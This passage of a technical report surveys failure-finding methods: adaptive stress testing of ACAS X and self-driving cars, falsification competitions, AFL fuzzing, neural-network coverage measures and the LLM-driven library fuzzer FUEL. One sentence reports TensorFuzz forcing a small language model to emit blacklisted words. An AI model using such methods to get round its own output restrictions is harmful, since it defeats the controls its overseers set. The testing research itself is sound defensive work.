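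The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. At each time step $t$ the surroundings do something uncertain, $x_t$, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's speed. Lee and colleagues call this a disturbance. A probability model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ says how likely each disturbance is when the simulator is in state $s_t$. If $E$ is the set of failure states, the problem is

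$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

Suppose the car can hit the pedestrian in two ways. The pedestrian may speed up just before the sensor overestimates the distance, each with a probability of 0.1, or the pedestrian may turn and sprint into the car's path, with a probability of 0.001. If ordinary behaviour at the other steps has a probability close to 1, the path with two disturbances has a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The search ranks this path above the sprint because it is ten times as likely, even though it needs two disturbances instead of one. A path that needed three disturbances of probability 0.1 would be as likely as the sprint, and one that needed four would be less likely.

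Multiplying the disturbances' probabilities assumes that the disturbances are independent once the state is known. If rain makes pedestrians hurry and also blurs the sensor, the two disturbances may occur together much more often than 1 time in 100. The search will underestimate the probability of that failure unless the simulator's state records the rain.

Lee and colleagues solve the problem with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions repeatedly and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The algorithm plays the surroundings, and its actions are the disturbances. The reward at each step is

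$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

The logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, which is what reinforcement learning maximizes. The two disturbances with probability 0.1 contribute −2.3 each, −4.6 in total, and the sprint contributes −6.9. The term $-d$ penalizes the miss distance, the closest that the run came to a failure, and so guides the search before it has found one. $R_E$ is a constant bonus, the same for a graze and a head-on crash, so once the search has found a failure, it can increase the reward only by finding a more probable one.

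The bonus has to be large. With $R_E = 0$, the path with two disturbances scores −4.6, while a run in which everybody behaves normally and the car stops 2 m short scores about −2, so the search would return the near miss as its best result. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) prevent this by penalizing every run that ends without a collision by 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian.

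### How tree search uses earlier runs

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Their copy was a compiled program whose internal state was inaccessible, so the search couldn't save a run halfway through and branch from there. Instead, the search controlled the simulator's random seeds. A seed sets the starting point of a random number generator, and the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run. To return to a point 12 seconds into an earlier run, the search replayed that run's first 12 seeds.

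Monte Carlo tree search arranges these runs as a tree. The root is the start of the encounter, each branch is a seed for the next second, and each node is the situation that a sequence of seeds leads to. A run starts at the root and follows seeds that the search has tried before, until it reaches a situation not yet in the tree. The search adds that situation as a node and finishes the run with random seeds. It then updates the average total reward that followed each seed along the path.

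These averages guide the next run. At a node $s$, the search picks the seed $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

where $Q(s,x)$ is the seed's average, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search has tried that seed there. Lee and colleagues set $c$ to 100. Suppose the search has visited a node 100 times. It has tried one seed 40 times with an average of −60, and another 5 times with an average of −75. The formula gives −60 + 34 = −26 for the well-tried seed and −75 + 96 = 21 for the other, so the search explores the one with the worse average. If that average stays at −75, its advantage disappears after about 15 more tries and the search returns to the better seed.

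With so many possible seeds, the search could pick a new one every time and never learn from the old ones. It therefore adds a seed to a node only while the node has fewer than $0.5\,N(s)^{0.85}$ seeds, which allows about 25 after 100 visits. A weakness of using seeds is that the search can reuse a promising disturbance or draw a new one, but can't make a small adjustment. This is because seeds have no meaningful order, so seed 501 doesn't produce a slightly stronger gust than seed 500.

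### Near mid-air collisions

The team got prototypes of ACAS X from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft broke the 500-foot and 100-foot separation limits given in the first section. In the simulations, both aircraft carried ACAS X and had noise-free sensors. The pilots always obeyed its instructions, responding 5 seconds after the first and 3 seconds after any later one. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. A statistical model based on US radar data supplied the starting positions and the probability of each manoeuvre.

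With 2,000 runs per encounter, the search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft swapped altitudes during the 5-second delay, so the pilot began the climb from underneath the other aircraft. The system reversed its instruction too late. Other failures involved fast turns, or pilots who manoeuvred hard in the wrong direction before obeying. In a few, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think these last cases are even rarer than their model implies, because the real system gives pilots an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out.

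The search also found failures in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs for each encounter. The most useful of these failures had a relatively high probability under the model. The aircraft coordinate in pairs by sending each other messages about which way to go. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages normally stays level while the others fly above or below it. In this failure, all three received contradictory messages and the system gave them the same vertical rate to fly, so they closed in on each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS. The three-aircraft encounters started evenly spaced around a circle, on courses that would meet after about 40 seconds. They weren't representative of real traffic, so the difference between their 25% failure rate and the 18% rate for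 two aircraft doesn't measure how much danger a third aircraft adds.

For comparison, the team ran plain random simulation on 100 two-aircraft encounters with the same amounts of computing time. Random simulation found no near mid-air collisions, however much of that time it had, while tree search found more when given more time. When tree search found none in an encounter, there may have been none reachable from the starting positions, or the search may have missed one.

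### One system against another

A developer who is replacing an old system also wants to know where the new one is worse. The differential version of adaptive stress testing runs the two systems in separate simulators with the same seeds. It adds a bonus to the search's score if the new system fails and subtracts the same amount if the old one fails. It also counts the two systems' miss distances with opposite signs, so the search pushes the new system towards a collision and the old one away from it. At each step, it adds the log-probabilities from both simulators to the score.

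Lee and colleagues ran this search on 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. Of these, 28 ended in a near mid-air collision when a later ACAS X prototype was the system under test and TCAS was the comparison, and 39 did when the roles were reversed. In one of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS avoided the collision because it warned both pilots earlier. The failure shows a drawback of how ACAS X waits longer to avoid unnecessary warnings, which cut the number of alerts by 52% in a large set of simulated encounters. In one TCAS failure, the pilots responded late, carrying out each instruction after the aircraft had already swapped altitudes, and the aircraft crossed three times before coming too close.

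The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because once the two systems give different instructions, the situations in the two simulators differ and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. Some differences in outcome may therefore come partly from how the pilots happened to fly afterwards.

These counts show how often the search found a failure, not how often accidents would happen in flight. The search found a collision from 18 of 100 starting positions after choosing among thousands of combinations of manoeuvres. If every encounter had one path to a collision with a probability of one in a million, a perfect search would find a failure in all 100 encounters. Researchers estimate accident rates by sampling manoeuvres as often as pilots make them. Lee and colleagues quote a study that did this for nearly 6 million encounters and put the probability of a near mid-air collision at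 0.00017 for the later ACAS X prototype, or about 1 in 5,700, and at 0.00022 for TCAS.

The counts of 28 paths for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS don't reliably measure how much better ACAS X is, because the ten paths kept from one encounter can be nearly identical. The 28 came from 10 encounters and the 39 from 22, so TCAS does 39% worse by paths and 120% worse by encounters. Both counts favour ACAS X, but only the sampling studies estimate the size of its advantage. In those studies, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by between 17% and 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

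### Pedestrians who walk into stopped cars

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. The search controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings. The team tried both tree search and deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose disturbances. Deep reinforcement learning found more likely collisions than tree search did, and used fewer simulation steps. One reason is that the random seeds in tree search add a little noise to every reading, so a long run accumulates many small disturbances that make the collision less probable without helping to cause it.

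A path that the method ranks as "more probable" may be less probable, because the team replaced the log-probability with a stand-in, $-\log(1 + M)$. For a single quantity, $M$ is the number of standard deviations by which a disturbance differs from its average. Under the bell curve that the team assumed, the true log-probability falls with the square of $M$. Two disturbances of 2 standard deviations lower it by 2 each, or 4 in total, and one disturbance of 4 standard deviations lowers it by 8, so the pair is about 55 times as probable. The stand-in falls by 2.2 for the pair but only 1.6 for the single large disturbance, so it ranks the less probable path higher.

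A more serious objection comes from Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, some of whom had helped to develop the method. They found that it tends to return failures that the car could not have avoided, and to return the same kind over and over. In their test, two cars approached a crosswalk with a pedestrian on each side, and a failure meant coming within half a metre. They asked for 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved up to it. An engineer can't fix anything in the car on the basis of that. (AV-Fuzzer, in the last section, had the same trouble with cars that drove into Apollo.)

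The probability model is partly at fault. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues assume that a pedestrian on average keeps going in the same direction at the same speed, wherever the car is, and note that real pedestrians may not. A model in which people avoid walking into stationary cars would make such a path improbable and steer the search toward others, but the search could still produce repetitive results.

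### Rewards for blame and for novelty

Corso and colleagues changed the reward instead. To deal with unavoidable failures, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that define a safe distance and what a driver must do when it is lost. With the team's settings, a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. If the gap ahead falls below that, the car must brake hard, and each time step in which it fails to do so counts as improper. A collision counts as a failure only if more than a chosen share of the run's time steps were improper.

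In a test with one pedestrian, most collisions under the original reward were not the car's fault. Under the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one collision, sensor noise led the car to drive straight into the pedestrian, who had walked out in front of it.

The search is only as good as its rules for assigning blame. In the version Corso and colleagues describe, a car has to respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. Suppose a pedestrian beside the road is already nearer than the safe stopping distance and then steps sideways into the lane. The sideways distance became unsafe last, so under these rules the car behaves properly as long as it doesn't swerve, even if it never brakes. To test how well the car brakes for people who step out late, as in this report's running example, a tester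 would need a different rule.

To deal with repetition, the team gave each new failure a bonus for differing from those already found. They divided each path into $n$ segments, took the centre $c^i$ of each segment, and averaged the distances between matching centres:

$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert$$

With the same number of search iterations on the crosswalk with two cars, the 25 failures changed as follows:

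| What happened | Original reward | Reward with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian got too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car got too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car got too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

This is an improvement, since 10 of the failures now point to something in the driving software. But 15 still involve pedestrians approaching the car, presumably by different routes, because the bonus measures where everyone went, not why the failure happened. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards for later work.

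### States that people call dangerous

Blame rules and probability models both require someone to specify what counts as improper or unlikely. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) study a case where this is difficult. On a simulated three-lane highway, the search controls the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test. At every step, each vehicle can change lane left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing, which gives 5⁸, or about 390,000, combinations. The vehicles also react to each other, so nobody has a good model of how probable each combination is.

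In one approach, people labeled moments from earlier runs as dangerous or not, and a neural network was trained on the labels. The search was then rewarded for reaching states that the network rated as dangerous. When the network's rating was uncertain, the reward relied more on the distance to the vehicle ahead. In one of two starting situations, the median share of each failing run that was unsafe under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety was 32%, compared with 21% when the reward used distance alone.

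This reward no longer includes probability, so the method doesn't look for the most likely failure, and its results could depend on very strange driving by the other eight vehicles. Du and Driggs-Campbell used the blame rules to judge the results but did not test them as a reward, so it is also unclear how much the people contributed beyond what those rules could have supplied.

### Sampling many failures instead of one

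All these rewards still rank failures and return the best. A different answer to repetition is to draw failures at random, each as often as it would occur among real failures. A path $\tau$ that fails then has probability

$$p(\tau \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(\tau)}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

and a path that does not fail has probability zero. Suppose the car can fail along one path with probability 0.01, or along any of 50 different paths with probability 0.001 each. The search for the most probable path returns the single one. But the other 50 add up to 0.05, so they make up five sixths of all failures, and a sampler would return one of them five times out of six.

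*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) argues that the most likely failure is worth knowing because no other failure is more likely. This is true of single paths if the search has found the real maximum. But the probability of the most likely path does not limit the total probability of failure, which in this example is 0.06, six times as high.

A tester can draw such a sample without knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$. One standard method starts from a failed run, makes a small random change to its disturbances and runs the simulator again. If the new run passes, the sampler keeps the old run. If the new run also fails, the sampler switches to it whenever it is more probable than the old one, and otherwise switches with a probability equal to the new run's probability divided by the old run's. Over many runs, the sampler visits each failing run in proportion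 to its probability. It can get stuck in one group of failures, because small changes may never lead to another group separated from it by many safe runs. It therefore usually needs starting points in several groups, and a search with a novelty bonus is one way to find them.

### Moving failures into a detailed simulator

Reinforcement learning may need tens of thousands of simulation steps to find one failure, which is slow in a simulator that models sensors in detail. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, find a failure in a faster, less detailed simulator and then adapt it to the detailed one. The search in the detailed simulator starts a few steps before the end of the failing run, so that only a short sequence has to be learned. Once the search can cause a failure from there, it starts a few steps earlier,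 and so on back to the beginning. If the search repeatedly finds no failure, the method rejects the original one as a product of the less detailed simulator.

In the largest of their comparisons, the two simulators differed in how the car perceived its surroundings. A direct search in the detailed simulator took 135,000 steps to find a collision. A search that started from a failure transferred from the less detailed simulator took 6,330, after 100,000 steps in the less detailed one. On DriveSim, NVIDIA's commercial simulator, the team's method found a failure in 4,060 steps and 10 hours. They report no direct search on DriveSim, but at that speed, the 44,800 steps that a direct search needed in two of their other comparisons would take more than four days.

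Starting from failures in the simpler simulator makes it harder to find failures that occur only in the detailed one. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that this could be a critical flaw if the aim were to estimate the total probability of failure, but they consider it much less of a problem for finding one likely and instructive failure.

### Falsification tools in 2026

By 2026, some falsification tools entered in the field's yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, also used tree search and reinforcement learning. Each tool gets up to 1,500 simulations to find an input that violates a requirement, and repeats the attempt ten times. The systems tested include an automatic transmission, a pacemaker, a neural network that positions a magnet, and a line of five cars that must keep their distance. The organizers rerun the submitted inputs on the systems their software supports to check that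 the inputs violate the requirement.

Eight tools took part in 2026, and Khandait and colleagues name no winner. A ranking would mean little anyway, because the teams ran their tools under different conditions. ATheNA's team studied each system and wrote an extra score for it by hand. Ψ-TaLiRo, a Python version of S-TaLiRo, spread one of its 1,500-simulation budgets across all the requirements for a system.

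The organizers' baseline, which draws inputs uniformly at random, may be the most informative entry. When every tool had to use the same input format, random testing violated 15 of 24 requirements in all ten attempts (excluding a group of artificial systems). It violated four more in some attempts and five in none. A tester therefore doesn't need an optimizer to violate most of the requirements in this benchmark, and only the harder ones show what an optimizer adds. One of these requires all the gaps between the five cars to stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. Random testing violated it in six of ten attempts, and those six took 397 simulations on average. ForeSee, which uses tree search, and CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward at each step for behaviour that contributes to the violation, both succeeded every time. ForeSee averaged 102 simulations and CRLFal averaged 40.

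GLLMPro, one of two new tools, uses GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to generate tests. The model proposes up to eight new tests at a time, based on the requirement, a description of the inputs and the robustness values of earlier tests. One requirement says that a vehicle must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Random testing never found a violation, but GLLMPro found one on its first simulation in all ten attempts. The prompt names the inputs "throttle" and "brake", so the model could guess without searching that full throttle with no braking is worth trying. The benchmark is also public, so the model may have seen solutions during training. The names are less useful when timing matters. For a requirement that fourth gear, once engaged, must stay engaged for 2.5 seconds, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average, compared with 48 for random testing.

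Khandait and colleagues also want tools to give useful information when they find no violation. Only Part-X, an algorithm within Ψ-TaLiRo, attempted this. It divides the input space into regions and gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of the space that violates the requirement. Some of its intervals can't be right. For the second-gear version of the gear rule, Part-X found violations in all ten attempts, but both ends of its interval are zero to the precision printed. Random testing needed 74 simulations on average to violate the same rule, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs violate it.

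## Coverage-guided fuzzing, from programs to neural networks, since 2013

A falsification tool needs a written requirement that it can turn into a score. For many programs the only obvious requirement is that they must not crash, which is hard to score because a run that almost crashed usually looks like any other run. Coverage-guided fuzzers instead record which parts of the program's code each input reached, and build new inputs from the ones that reached something new. Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) in November 2013, and it quickly became one of the most widely used tools of this kind. It has found bugs in Firefox, PHP, OpenSSL and many other common programs.

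### How AFL chooses what to alter next

AFL starts with at least one sample input, such as a short sound file for an audio player, and keeps a queue of inputs. It takes the next file in the queue, removes blocks that don't affect which code runs, and makes many altered copies. It flips bits, adds and subtracts small numbers, and overwrites bytes with values that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest possible integer. It runs the program on each copy. If a copy makes the program crash or hang, AFL saves it for a person to examine. If a copy reaches new code, AFL adds it to the queue to alter later. It discards the rest. This is a kind of genetic search that uses new coverage in place of a fitness score.

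Suppose a program accepts a file only if it starts with the letters RIFF, and checks the letters one at a time. Four random bytes have a 1 in 256⁴ chance of passing, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that replaces one of the four bytes with a random value on each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the first letter right. When it does, the program reaches new code, the check for the second letter, so the fuzzer stores the file and alters it in later runs. Each letter takes 1,024 runs on average, so all four take about 4,100 if the fuzzer always alters the newest stored file.

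If the program compares all four letters in a single step, its coverage doesn't change until all four are right, so the fuzzer has to guess all four at once. A yes-or-no variable caused the same problem for a search guided by a score. AFL partly solves this by letting testers supply a dictionary of likely strings.

AFL also counts how often a run makes each jump between blocks of code, and sorts the counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If a loop has already run five times, a file that makes it run six times does not count as new coverage, but one that makes it run eight times does. Without these ranges, almost any change in a file's length could count as new coverage, and near-copies could fill the queue.

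### Measuring coverage inside a network

A tester learns very little about a neural network from code coverage. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that a network is basically a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every number. Most branches in the code depend on the size of the matrices, not on the numbers in them. The network therefore runs the same lines for a photograph of a pedestrian as for one of an empty road, and the difference in its answer comes from its weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of each network's Python code, and for most networks one input was enough.

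Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage* as a substitute. A neuron is one of the small computing units that make up a network, and each neuron outputs a number for each input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test:

$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tests and $N$ is the set of neurons. Take a network with four neurons, two test images and a threshold of 0.5:

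| What the neuron responds to | Output for a face | Output for a red car | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes |
| Red | 0.0 | 0.7 | yes |
| Noses | 0.6 | 0.1 | yes |
| Fur | 0.2 | 0.3 | no |

Each image alone activates two neurons, which gives a coverage of 50%. Together they activate three of the four, or 75%. The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.25 the same two images cover all four neurons, and at 0.75 they cover only one. (Real neurons seldom respond to one nameable thing, as Pei and colleagues note.)

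The next test is a picture of a clown, which produces outputs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Pei and colleagues use a red nose as their example of a rare combination that ordinary testing would miss and that might lead a network to mistake a face for a car. But adding the clown leaves neuron coverage at 75%, because the car has already activated the neuron for red and the face has already activated the one for noses.

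Odena and Goodfellow object to neuron coverage for this reason and because it is too easy to satisfy. They cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random images of handwritten digits covered close to 100% of a network's neurons. Their own tool, TensorFuzz, treats the neurons' outputs for each input as a single point in space. It keeps a new input if its point is more than a set distance $L$ from the nearest point of any stored input. The clown is 0.71 from the face and 0.51 from the red car, so with $L$ set to 0.4 TensorFuzz would keep it. If $L$ is too small, nearly every input counts as new, and if it is too large, almost none do. The tester has to find a useful value by trial and choose which neurons to track. Tracking only the last layer, or the one before it, was often enough.

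### Recognizing a failure without labels

AFL detects a failure when a program crashes. A neural network rarely crashes. It returns an answer for almost any input, so someone would normally have to label each generated image to check whether the network's answer was right. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this labeling.

DeepXplore compares networks trained for the same task. If two of them classify an image as a car and the third classifies it as a face, at least one is wrong. This is *differential testing*, which programmers had long used for ordinary software. It can't detect an error that all the networks share, and networks trained on the same data may well share many. It also doesn't identify which network is wrong, though a majority vote gives a reasonable guess.

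TensorFuzz can look for numerical errors, such as a calculation that returns "not a number" (NaN), the standard result of an undefined operation like dividing zero by zero. A tester can recognize this error without knowing the correct answer. The check is reliable but covers only a small part of what can go wrong, because most misclassified images produce valid numbers.

*Metamorphic testing* changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output and checks whether the output changes. DeepTest, a tool by Tian and colleagues, blurs or shears road images and looks for changes in a network's steering. A network that makes the same steering error on both versions passes the test. The tester also has to decide which changes shouldn't matter and how large a difference to allow. A slight blur shouldn't affect the steering, but a heavy one could hide the edge of the road, and turning a handwritten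 6 upside down makes it a 9.

### What DeepXplore found

DeepXplore does not alter inputs at random, as AFL does. A network's output changes smoothly with its input, so calculus gives the effect of each pixel on any neuron. DeepXplore starts with an image $x$ that every network assigns to the same class $c$, chooses one network $j$ at random, and changes the image in steps that raise

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

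$F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence that the image belongs to class $c$. The first term keeps the other networks confident in their original answer, and the second lowers network $j$'s confidence in it. The third term raises the output of a neuron $n$ that no earlier test has activated, so earlier tests influence the next one. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the terms. When the networks disagree, DeepXplore saves the image, updates its record of activated neurons and moves on.

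For each network, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements from 2,000 starting inputs, averaging about one a second on a laptop. In the best-known example, a network based on NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design steered left when shown a photograph of a bend but right, towards the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker copy.

These counts show that the networks were fragile, but they are little evidence of whether neuron coverage helped. In nearly all the image experiments, DeepXplore could only brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, so the formula only determined which of the two to do at each step. A tester could look for the same failures by trying each brightness level in turn, but Pei and colleagues don't report a comparison with that method.

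Pei and colleagues compared runs with and without the coverage term on images of handwritten digits. With the term, the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements in each of three experiments. They accept this because the "diversity" of the disagreements rose by 7% to 30%, although neuron coverage rose by only about one percentage point. However, they measured diversity as the average distance between a generated image and the image it started from. This distance measures how much the image was altered, and two heavily altered images can fail for the same reason.

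### What TensorFuzz found

TensorFuzz is closer to AFL. It keeps a store of inputs, picks recently added ones more often, and alters them with random noise. Odena and Goodfellow first tested it on a network that classified handwritten digits with 98% accuracy but contained a deliberately careless calculation. No image in the dataset caused a numerical error, but in each of its ten runs TensorFuzz found an input that did. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. DeepXplore's formula would be hard to adapt to this task because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN.

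The second experiment compared a network that used 32-bit numbers with a copy that used 16-bit numbers to save memory. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. For 70% of its starting images, TensorFuzz found an altered version on which the networks disagreed. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of alterations. TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4, which is a lot if pixels run from 0 to 1, though Odena and Goodfellow state that nearly all such images still clearly show the original digit.

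TensorFuzz was also used to try to make a small language model, trained on Shakespeare to write one character at a time, produce ten blacklisted words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of them and random search got it to produce one, but this is weak evidence because each method was run only once.

The gap in the first two experiments is too large to be luck, but its cause is less clear. A fuzzer that stores altered inputs and alters them again can move further and further from its starting images, even if its rule for storing them is poor. Odena and Goodfellow didn't include a comparison with a fuzzer that stored inputs at random, so their results don't show how much the distance measure contributed.

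### Does raising neuron coverage find more failures?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggested that the failures attributed to high coverage came instead from the search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues then tested the value of coverage on a much larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020).

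They took two standard algorithms for making adversarial images and added a term that rewards activity spread evenly across a layer's neurons, which tends to activate neurons that were inactive. They varied the weight on this term from 0 to 100,000. Each test set began with 100 images, in equal numbers from each class. Across eight networks, for handwritten digits, small photographs and steering, they produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images. For each network, algorithm and coverage threshold, they calculated how strongly neuron coverage correlated with three desirable qualities:

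| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look, by automatic measures | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the network's answers spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

This is strong evidence that raising neuron coverage isn't a dependable way to find failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues also write that raising it is likely to harm failure detection, but the correlations support that claim less well. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative, as the first row shows, 23 were positive, and most were weak. The relationship also varied between networks. Both strong positive correlations came from the same digit classifier, and for ResNet56, a widely used photograph classifier, five of the eight correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6. Coverage might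 therefore help with some networks, but a tester can't know which ones in advance.

Raising the weight on the added term gives clearer evidence of harm. As the weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%. Some loss is unavoidable when a search pursues a second goal, and more natural or more varied failures could have made up for it, but the other two rows of the table show no sign of either.

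The added term raised coverage by only 5% to 23% of its original value on average, depending on the threshold, so the study provides little evidence about much larger increases. It also counts only adversarial images as failures, although a network can fail on ordinary photographs too. However, *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that Li and others, using unaltered images, found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its images that the network got wrong. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, but they don't call it useless.

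*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated earlier work by Yan and colleagues and confirmed that coverage-driven searches find fewer defects than searches that follow the network's gradients. However, retraining on the failures from gradient searches did not repair those that coverage searches had found. The two approaches therefore seem to find partly different failures, so a tester who wants variety might have reason to use both.

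### Replies from the defenders

Supporters of coverage have mostly replied with new measures. *NPC* (2022) tracks the paths by which a network reaches its decision. In most of its experiments, coverage rose as the test set included more misclassified or adversarial images. But a test generator needs raising coverage to lead to failures, and this result doesn't establish that, because coverage may also rise with inputs that the network handles correctly.

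In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed another measure, NLC, which has no threshold. For each layer, it averages the sizes of all the variances and covariances, which describe how much each neuron's output varies and how far pairs of neurons vary together. It then adds up these averages across layers. Combinations of neurons now affect the score, which at least deals with the problem of the clown.

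Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that NLC has a serious flaw of its own, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, so the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests at ±5 come first, the final score is 62.5, and if those at ±10 come first, it is 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. A test generator that uses NLC could therefore discard a useful test near ±5 only because more extreme tests came earlier.

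Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the average with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs fill. They admit that this is slower to compute and doesn't solve the basic problems. The determinant is also zero unless there are more tests than neurons in the layer, so for a layer of 4,096 neurons, the first 4,096 tests would give a generator no guidance.

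Kim and colleagues also question whether a good coverage measure should rise whenever a test set contains more failures. A single test that crashes a program usually covers less code than a broad set of tests that all pass. This is a fair defence of using coverage to find neglected areas, but it weakens the case for using coverage to choose the next test, because a measure that isn't meant to track failures can't be expected to lead to them. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still guide a generator, and they call Yuan and colleagues' experiment on that use properly designed.

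Recent test generators mostly rely on other signals. The car and drone tools in the earlier sections, such as RILaST (2025) and SimFusion (2026), score simulation outcomes. Testers of the software that runs neural networks can go back to code coverage and also use error messages and written analyses of earlier results.

### Testing the library instead of the network

A network can give a wrong answer because its weights are wrong, or because the software library that does the arithmetic has a bug. Retraining may fix the weights but not the bug, which can affect every network that uses the library. Code coverage is informative again when testing the library, because the library contains separate code for many operations, data types and matrix shapes.

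Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, built a fuzzer named FUEL for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most popular such libraries. One language model writes a short program that defines a small neural network and its input. FUEL runs the program in two ways: directly, and through the library's compiler, which rearranges the calculation to make it faster. The results should match, so this is differential testing again. There are three possible outcomes:

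- If the outputs differ noticeably, or only one version crashes, FUEL records a possible bug.
- If both versions crash, the test program itself is probably invalid, and FUEL keeps the error message.
- If both run and agree, FUEL records which lines of the library the program reached.

A second language model reads the program and its result, then writes an explanation and a strategy for the next test. The first model writes a new program from that analysis. In one case, an operation that shifts binary digits to the right gave wrong results in the compiled version. The resulting strategy was to try the opposite operation, a left shift, and the next test found the same kind of bug there. A fuzzer that recorded only whether each test added coverage would have had no information linking the two operations.

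Language models tend to choose popular operations that have already been tested thoroughly, so FUEL also suggests one to three operations for each new program. It uses simulated annealing to find a combination with a high average value. An operation's value falls each time a program uses it and each time it is involved in an invalid test, and rises with the number of new lines of code it has helped to reach. Every operation starts with a value of 1. After one valid use, FUEL's formula gives it a value of 0.33 if the use reached no new lines, or 0.97 if it reached 100.

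Yang and colleagues reported 104 bugs, 98 of them in PyTorch. The developers confirmed 93 and had fixed 53 by the time the paper came out. They rejected five because the numerical differences were too small to matter, so the oracle produced a few false alarms. Fourteen of the bugs received CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for security flaws.

In runs of 1,000 tests, FUEL covered 4.48% more lines of PyTorch and 9.14% more of TensorFlow than the best of four other fuzzers. The 24-hour runs on PyTorch gave a more interesting result:

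| Fuzzer | Tests | Lines covered | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUEL | 3,587 | 97,195 | 8 |
| TitanFuzz | 40,721 | 98,487 | 0 |
| NeuRI | 632,310 | 92,274 | 2 |
| WhiteFox | 7,651 | 88,390 | 1 |
| NNSmith | 103,248 | 87,922 | 1 |

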